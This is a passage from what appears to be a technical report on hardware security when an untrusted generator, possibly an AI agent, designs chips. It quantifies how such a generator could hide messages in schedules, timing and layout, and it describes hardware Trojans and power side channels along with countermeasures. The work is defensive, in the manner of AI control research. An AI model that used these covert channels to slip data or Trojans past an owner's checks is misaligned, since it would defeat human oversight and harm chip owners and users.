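A message in a schedule is also hard to remove at later stages. In *Behavioral Synthesis Techniques for Intellectual Property Protection*, Koushanfar, Hong and Potkonjak hide signatures mainly in the choice of which values share a register, but they say that scheduling can hold signatures too. They report that the owner can still detect a signature after changes during logic synthesis or layout. Normalising the names and order of statements in the RTL would therefore not remove such a message, but scheduling the algorithm again with a trusted tool would replace the schedule that holds it.

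### Proving that timing does not depend on secrets

The owner can also let the generator choose the timing and require a proof that no secret affects it. Programmers call such code "constant-time", but Deutschmann, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *A Scalable Formal Verification Methodology for Data-Oblivious Hardware*, point out that the time can vary with public information, such as which instructions a program contains.

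Processor makers already offer a promise of this kind. *Let's DOIT* describes modes on Intel and Arm processors in which the timing of listed instructions should not depend on the values they work on, even on future models. The makers do not promise an exact number of cycles.

*When a Patch is Not Enough* (2018) found that standard hardware security tools of the time tracked where data could go but not how many cycles it took, so they could not check timing guarantees.

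### Comparing two copies

The secrecy check described earlier compares two copies of a design that hold different secrets. To check timing, the owner compares only the signals that show when something happens, such as ready and valid. *Processor Hardware Security Vulnerabilities and their Detection by Unique Program Execution Checking* (2018) applies the two-copy idea to processors. A program "executes uniquely" if the secret doesn't affect the value of any register the program can read, in any clock cycle.

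Deutschmann and colleagues adapted this method to timing. They divide a unit's inputs and outputs into data, such as the numbers to multiply, and control, such as the handshake signals. The requirement is:

same starting state AND same control inputs from then on ⇒ same control outputs from then on

The data inputs may differ between the copies. Checking a large design from reset would take too many cycles, so the tool can check one cycle from an arbitrary starting point. If control registers that match before the cycle must also match after it, they will match in every later cycle too.

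An engineer has to find out which registers control the timing. For a unit that computes SHA-512, a relative of SHA-256, Deutschmann and colleagues began by requiring all 37 internal signals to match. Each failed proof showed a difference spreading into some signal. If that signal only held intermediate results, they removed it from the list and tried again. The proof succeeded with five signals left on the list. They say the procedure can take less than an hour.

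The method found many leaks in designs that nobody had tampered with. An RSA unit took longer when its key contained more 1s. The divider in CVA6, an open-source processor, took longer when its two operands differed more in size. An honest engineer who wants speed can easily introduce such a leak, so a generator that did the same would not look suspicious.

Ibex, the processor used in OpenTitan, has a mode that is supposed to make timing independent of data. The mode turns off shortcuts in multiplication and division, and delays untaken branches so that they take as long as taken ones. Deutschmann and colleagues confirmed these protections but found one leak. A memory access that crosses a word boundary becomes two requests instead of one, so the number of requests reveals something about the address. The researchers reported the leak to lowRISC, which clarified the documentation and said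 it would consider a fix.

Proofs on large processors have since become much faster. *H-Houdini*, published in 2025, breaks one large proof into many small ones that computers can solve in parallel. It identifies instructions that can process secret data without revealing it through their timing. Identifying them took under 10 seconds on Rocket, a simple open-source processor. On BOOM, which executes instructions out of order, it took between 6 minutes and 3.3 hours depending on the processor's size, according to *Scalable Verification With Applications to Hardware Security*.

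Another difficulty besides size is that a signal may matter only in some phases of a calculation and hold leftover secret data the rest of the time, as Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Guarded Equivalence Predicates for Scalable Formal Hardware Information-Flow Verification*. Their tool tries to prove that the two copies agree in the phases when the signal matters. It completed two proofs in 34 to 90 seconds that earlier methods had not finished in half an hour. Every method they tried still exceeded the time limit on a floating-point multiplier.

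### Tracking secrets in one copy

Information-flow tracking needs only one copy of the design. A tool adds a "taint" bit to each signal, which is 1 if a secret may have influenced the signal. For an AND gate with inputs a and b, the output is tainted if

(a is tainted AND b is tainted) OR (a is tainted AND b = 1) OR (b is tainted AND a = 1)

If a is secret and b is a public 0, the output is 0 whatever a is, so it stays untainted. A simpler rule that taints the output whenever either input is tainted needs less logic but raises many false alarms. To test timing, engineers taint the secret data and check whether the taint reaches the signal that shows an instruction has finished.

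The added logic can make simulation very slow. In *Efficient Hardware Information-Flow Tracking for Pre-Silicon Security Testing*, Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that an existing precise method slowed simulation of the largest version of BOOM 144-fold. Their own tool starts with the simple rules and makes them more precise only where they cause false alarms. Across Ibex, Rocket and four sizes of BOOM, this cut the average slowdown from about 35-fold to 1.8-fold.

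Fan and colleagues then ran 200,000 tests on each processor, each with 50 random instructions that were supposed to be safe, and found no leak. This is weaker evidence than a proof, since random tests would probably miss a timing leak with a rare trigger.

### A proof that covers results and timing

The most complete recent proof is in *Granite*. Lau and colleagues start from the refinement paradox, which also affects timing. If a specification allows an interrupt after any of several instructions, a processor could leak a secret bit by taking the interrupt immediately only when the bit is 1. They therefore require the timing to be a fixed function of public information. The specification doesn't say which function, so different designs can have different timing.

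One of their examples is a multiplier that finishes in one cycle if either operand is 0 and takes longer otherwise. Its specification allows the timing to depend on whether an operand is 0, but on nothing else about the operands. The proof compares the multiplier with a "shadow" copy that receives dummy operands and only that fact about the real ones. If the two always finish in the same cycle, the real operands can't have affected the timing in any other way.

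Lau and colleagues used this approach to prove the results and timing of a four-stage processor with branch prediction and interrupts. Their list of public information initially omitted the address that the processor jumps to after an interrupt. A program can set this address, and it affects later timing, so they could not complete the proof until they added it to the list.

The method suits an untrusted generator because a computer checks the proof, so the owner doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the processor. The owner still has to trust the specification, the model of memory, the proof checker and a 200-line program that prints the design in a version of Verilog. The processor supports only a small instruction set and runs one thread. The proof doesn't cover power consumption or delays within a clock cycle.

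The proof also does not constrain the data lines while valid is low, so they could carry a secret. An owner worried about Fern's idle-bus Trojan needs an override on those lines as well.

### How much performance the generator can still add

| Remedy | Who chooses the cycle | What the generator can still improve |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle-exact specification | owner | the logic that has to fit into the fixed number of cycles |
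| Trusted scheduler | trusted tool | the algorithm |
| Proof of secret-independent timing | generator | the algorithm, the schedule and any shortcut that depends only on public data |

The proof preserves the most performance. If a generator finds a way to answer every request in two cycles instead of eight, the owner gets the full speedup. A trusted scheduler may miss a better schedule that a generator found by searching longer, because finding the best schedule is an NP-complete problem.

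None of the remedies allows shortcuts that depend on secrets. Ibex limits this loss by making its fixed timing optional, so a program can turn it on for encryption and use the shortcuts the rest of the time.

A proof still leaves the generator one channel. The generator could store a text in the design and use the number of requests so far to select which bits of the text each answer's cycle encodes. The number of requests is public, so the proof would succeed, and 1,000 answers from the eight-cycle unit could carry 3,000 bits of the text. Releasing every answer in a fixed cycle would block this channel too, and the owner needs to do so only at outputs that an outsider can time.

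## What can still be hidden in layout?

Even if the owner fixes every output, state code and clock cycle, someone still has to choose where each gate sits on the silicon and which path each wire takes. These choices don't change what the chip computes, but they can carry a message to anyone who sees the layout, and they affect how much the chip's power use and delays reveal about a secret. How much control an untrusted generator keeps over these choices depends mainly on who runs the layout tools.

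### Why an equivalence check misses the layout

A netlist contains gates and connections, but no positions or lengths. An equivalence checker turns the netlist into formulas over 0s and 1s, so two layouts of the same netlist give the same formulas. Engineers check the layout separately. One program extracts the gates and connections from the drawn shapes and compares them with the netlist. Others check that the factory can make the shapes and that every signal arrives before the next clock tick.

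These checks set limits and allow variation within them. If the clock ticks every 1,000 picoseconds, a signal can take 600 or 900 picoseconds and still pass. Kahng and Liu (2026), in *Kerckhoffs-Compliant Watermarking for Physical Design IP Protection*, note that two layouts of one netlist can differ substantially in timing and power consumption.

### How much a layout can carry

The best evidence again comes from watermarking. *Robust IP Watermarking Methodologies for Physical Design* (Kahng, Mantik and colleagues, 1998) presented the first watermarks for placement and routing. A chip's standard gates, called cells, sit in horizontal rows, and the signature determined whether certain cells had to be in an odd or an even row. The researchers marked 1,792 of the 12,857 cells in an industrial design, and 1,740 of those ended up in the right kind of row. This made the wiring about 4% longer.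 Marking 224 cells made it 1% longer.

Kahng and Liu's newer method uses three kinds of choice. It sets the left-to-right order of two or three neighbouring cells. It also sets whether a clock buffer, an amplifier that passes the clock signal on, drives an odd or even number of registers. Finally, each wiring layer has a preferred direction, and the method discourages selected nets (the wires that connect particular gates) from running against it. The table shows how many marks four designs held:

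| Design | Cells | Marked cell groups | Marked clock buffers | Marked nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 60,632 | 128 | 24 | 1,417 |
| SweRV | 102,834 | 89 | 24 | 2,151 |
| Ariane | 190,249 | 124 | 24 | 3,945 |
| BP | 96,085 | 49 | 24 | 2,054 |

Each cell group or clock buffer holds at least one bit. The researchers capped the number of marked clock buffers at 24, so a layout could probably hold more. A single net doesn't hold a readable bit, because the verifier compares the average for the marked nets with the average for the rest. The routing marks were still at least 650 bits strong in every design, by the measure used earlier for watermarks. All the marks together changed total wire length and power by less than 1%.

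Kahng and Liu also tested designs for a smaller manufacturing technology, whose rules forbid wires that run against the preferred direction. Those designs had no room for the routing marks, so a strict manufacturing rule can remove a hiding place.

An owner can't count on finding a message of this kind. Kahng and Liu trained a classifier on the true locations of the marks, which a real searcher would not have. For cell order, it scored 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier scored 0.99 on an older method, *ICMarks* (2024), which marks a layout by keeping chosen cells inside one region.

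Small repairs don't reliably erase a message either. Random changes defeated the cell-order marks only after altering 20–70% of the eligible groups. Rerouting every marked net still left a detectable trace, because the surrounding wires limited the new routes. As with the watermarks described earlier, the owner can remove the marks by placing and routing the whole design again from the netlist.

To read such a message, someone needs the layout file or detailed images of the chip.

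### When the generator supplies the layout

A generator that delivers the finished layout keeps all of this freedom. AI systems already do parts of this work, such as positioning large blocks like memories. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) explains that Google's AlphaChip divides the chip area into a grid and places one block at a time. Newer systems use diffusion models, which turn random noise into a solution in many small steps and can position all the blocks together. *EGGPlacer* (2026) describes one that also accounts for heat and where the small cells will go later.

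Suppose a design has 100 large blocks and each has ten positions that are about equally good. The choice of positions can then hide about 332 bits (100 × log2 10). Exact coordinates can hide more, because their last digits hardly affect the chip's quality. An owner who wants to keep the AI system's block positions can round them to a coarse grid and let a trusted tool place the cells and route the wires.

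Some AI agents now produce the whole layout. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an agent that started from a 219-word requirements document and delivered the layout of a small RISC-V processor 12 hours later. It wrote the RTL, ran the open-source OpenROAD layout tools, and changed the design after reading the timing results. If such an agent were untrusted, the owner could check the logic of the final file but could not tell why a particular cell was where it was.

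Agents still fail more often than they succeed at turning specifications into layouts. *IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) reports 396 attempts by six agents, in which only 25.0% of the final digital designs and 35.2% of the analog ones met the benchmark's requirements.

Companies are nevertheless starting to use agents on large chips. According to Evertiq's *Socionext expands agentic AI to large-scale SoC physical design* (2026), the chip company Socionext is applying a Cadence agent to the layout of a large 3-nanometre chip. Downing (2026), in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*, writes that the agents from Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens "all answer to older tools".

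A cautious owner should benefit when an agent's contribution is a list of commands for a conventional tool, because the owner can delete the commands that have no clear engineering purpose and run the tool again without the agent. Running the original script unchanged would only reproduce the agent's choices.

### When a trusted tool does the layout

A generator that submits only RTL can still influence a trusted layout tool through placement hints, module structure and names.

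A hint is an instruction such as "keep these cells together" or "put this block in the top left corner". In the 1998 routing experiment, Kahng and colleagues used hints to mark a layout. They gave an unmodified commercial router a list of nets that should avoid running against the preferred direction. In one design, 315 of the 320 listed nets carried the mark afterwards, and the total wire length did not increase. An owner should therefore delete every hint that comes from the generator. If a hint improves the chip, the owner can review it and add it back.

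A design's module structure affects where its layout has empty space. In *A Zero-overhead Flow for Security Closure*, Eslami, Johara and colleagues (2025) found that a design without internal modules tends to have gaps around its edge. In a chip with 64 copies of a small processor, gaps also appeared at the boundaries between the copies. A generator that divides a design into modules can therefore influence where the gaps fall.

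Before layout, the owner can flatten the design (merge all its modules) and rename the cells and nets, since layout tools may break ties by name, as synthesis tools do. If a chip is too big to lay out in one piece, the owner can draw new module boundaries instead of using the generator's.

Layout tools can also react strongly to tiny changes. Eslami and colleagues' program has a setting for how many nets it reroutes in each round. With a value of 105, one test circuit broke a manufacturing rule early on, and the program stopped with a poor result. With 106, this didn't happen.

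A generator could try to exploit this sensitivity by testing many versions of its code, but layout takes longer than synthesis. Kahng and Liu's smallest design took about 24 minutes to lay out. At that speed, finding a version that sets 20 chosen bits would take about 17 days on 1,000 computers, compared with the 17 hours estimated earlier for synthesis. A generator that could predict the layout without a full run would need less time.

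A random seed drawn after submission makes this search much less useful, as it does for synthesis. In layout, the seed can vary the cells' starting positions and the order in which the tool routes the nets. But layout tools put connected cells close together to keep wires short, so the structure of the generator's circuit still affects the layout.

### What power and delays reveal

A layout can also affect what an attacker learns about a key that someone loads years after the chip was designed. When a wire changes from 0 to 1, the chip draws energy equal to

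*C* × *V*²

where *V* is the supply voltage and *C* is the capacitance of the wire and the gates it drives. A longer wire has more capacitance, so it uses more energy.

Some security chips use two wires for each secret bit. One rises when the bit is 0 and the other when it is 1, so exactly one rises in every cycle. If the wires have the same capacitance, the chip uses the same power for both values. But if one wire has a capacitance of 10 femtofarads and the other has 12, then at one volt the chip draws 10 femtojoules for one value and 12 for the other. This layout reveals the bit through its power use, even though it has the same netlist as the layout with matched wires.

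The difference is tiny compared with the electrical noise from the rest of the chip, so an attacker has to average many measurements. The number needed grows with the square of the ratio of the noise to the difference. If better wire matching makes the difference ten times smaller, the attacker needs 100 times as many measurements.

Delays within a clock cycle can leak information as well. If both inputs of an XOR gate change from 0 to 1, its output should be 0 before and after. But if one input arrives late because its wire is longer, the output briefly rises to 1 and falls again. This is called a glitch, and it uses extra power. If a secret determines whether the inputs change, the glitch reveals something about the secret. The register after the gate stores the correct 0 with or without the glitch, so the leak would not show up in the cycle-by-cycle timing proofs described earlier.

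Glitches are a particular problem for masking, which protects a secret by splitting it into random parts so that no single signal reveals it. A glitch can briefly depend on several of those parts at once. *Side-Channel Hardware Trojan for Provably-Secure SCA-Protected Implementations* (2019) concerns Trojans in circuits with provably secure protection against side-channel attacks, so a proof about the logic may not be enough to show that a chip is secure.

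The layout also helps determine which register bits fail first when an attacker makes the clock tick too soon, as in the attack on the SHA-256 controller.

Most secure layout tools don't deal with power leakage. Eslami and colleagues say their method doesn't address it directly, but argue that moving cells doesn't help an attacker because the same gates still handle the secret. This argument is reasonable for an unprotected circuit, which leaks in any layout, but less convincing for a circuit that relies on matched wires, because moving a cell changes the wires' lengths.

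*PoSyn* (2025) presents a synthesis method that accounts for power side channels. But synthesis happens before wire lengths are final, so the owner still has to test the finished layout or the chip.

To test for leakage, engineers typically record the chip's power use many times with one fixed input and many times with random inputs. At each moment in the recording, they calculate

*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

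where *m* is the average power in each group, *s*² is the variance and *n* is the number of recordings. Engineers commonly treat a value above 4.5 or below −4.5 as evidence of leakage. A smaller value means only that the test found no leak with that many recordings. The owner should repeat the test at unusual voltages, temperatures and clock speeds, because all three change the delays.

### The last step on a programmable chip

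A programmable chip, or FPGA, has a fixed physical layout. When it starts, it loads a configuration file that sets what each small block of logic does and which wires connect the blocks. The tools produce this file at the end of the design process.

*Malicious LUT* (2016) demonstrated a Trojan that exploits this last step. The design behaves as its RTL specifies, and passes formal checks, until the place-and-route tool writes the configuration file. From then on, the malicious behaviour is always active. The survey *Security of Cloud FPGAs* (2020) describes a demonstration with open-source tools in which such a Trojan gave an attacker privileges on the chip.

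The attack requires control of the layout tool, so a generator that only writes RTL couldn't carry it out if the tools are trustworthy. An AI agent that can modify the tools or replace the file might be able to.

One response is to check the configuration file itself. *On the Detection and Circumvention of Bitstream-level Trojans in FPGAs* (Ahmed and Platzner, 2022) describes a method called proof-carrying hardware, in which the supplier delivers a proof with the file and the owner checks the proof against the file before loading it. This method detected the 2016 Trojan on the iCE40 family of chips. Extending it to other chips may be hard because the checker has to understand the file's format, and *How to Attack the IoT with Hardware Trojans* (Paar, 2017) describes configuration files as complex and proprietary.

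Checking the configuration file can also miss a Trojan. Ahmed, Wiersema and Platzner, in *Malicious Routing*, presented one that stays disconnected even in that file and becomes connected only when someone programs the chip. An owner therefore has to trust the programming software too, or examine the chip after programming.

*Trojan Awakener* (2021) describes a laser imaging method that detected changes as small as one bit in a logic block's settings, as well as small changes in routing. To use it, the owner needs a trustworthy image for comparison, laboratory equipment and physical access to the chip.

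Someone could also alter a clean configuration file later. In experiments Paar reports, altered files exposed the key in all 16 AES designs tested, after about two hours on average. Encrypting the file did not prevent this unless the chip also checked a code that proved the file was unchanged. An owner should use such a code regardless of who designed the circuit.

### Changes at the foundry

Most chip companies send their layouts to an outside factory, called a foundry. A dishonest employee there, or someone who intercepts the file, can change a clean layout. Having a trusted tool choose the don't-care values doesn't prevent this, because the change comes after all the owner's checks.

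A hardware Trojan can be hidden in a very small layout change. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) studied swaps between standard cells of the same width, using electron-microscope images of chips from four generations of manufacturing technology. At 28 nanometres, the smallest, five pairs of cells with different functions were indistinguishable by their measure. One pair was an inverter and a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged.

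They then made layouts of the Ibex processor and swapped a few cells in the logic that checks a program's privileges. Two swaps in the 28-nanometre version, or three in a 65-nanometre version, made the check always succeed. They didn't manufacture these chips, but the earlier images contained nearly all the cells needed to judge how the chips would look.

The owner can easily prevent these particular swaps by telling the synthesis and layout tools not to use the lookalike cells, but this doesn't protect against every change. *LIB-TRAP* (2026) considers malicious circuitry inside a standard cell, which matters because foundries often supply the cell library. Paar describes changes to the chemical treatment of the silicon that leave all the metal layers unchanged. Other researchers later detected these changes with an electron microscope. Paar also noted that, as of 2017, nobody had found a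 real hardware Trojan outside academic research.

Adding new logic, unlike swapping cells, requires empty space. Eslami and colleagues tested 12 circuits whose cells filled 94–98% of the available area. Each still had between 1 and 15 gaps of at least 20 adjacent empty sites, enough room for a Trojan under their threat model. Their program moves nearby cells into each gap until no gap that large remains. In one circuit, it moved 58 cells to remove five gaps.

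The program removed every such gap in all 12 circuits. A combined score for power, speed, area and rule violations worsened by only 0.13% on average. By the researchers' comparison, earlier methods cost more:

| Method | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| SALSy | 1.6–18.8% more leakage power, the power a circuit uses even when nothing switches |
| ASSURER | 2–14% more total power |
| GDSII-Guard | up to 18% more power, with some gaps left open |

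A second program from the same team makes it harder to read sensitive wires with a probe by moving them to lower layers and widening the wires above them. In one AES circuit, this reduced the exposure score by about a quarter.

Filling the gaps makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out. *TroLLoc* (2024) warns that some advanced Trojans may need only about 20 sites, and that an attacker can free up space before adding the Trojan. *TroLLoc* combines a dense layout with logic locking, which makes the circuit work correctly only with a secret key. Eslami and colleagues note that the chip then needs tamper-proof memory to store the key.

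Inspection can catch some of what these measures miss. Dorschel and colleagues note that the realistic high-resolution methods usually destroy the chip, so an owner can inspect only a small sample and has to assume the rest are the same.
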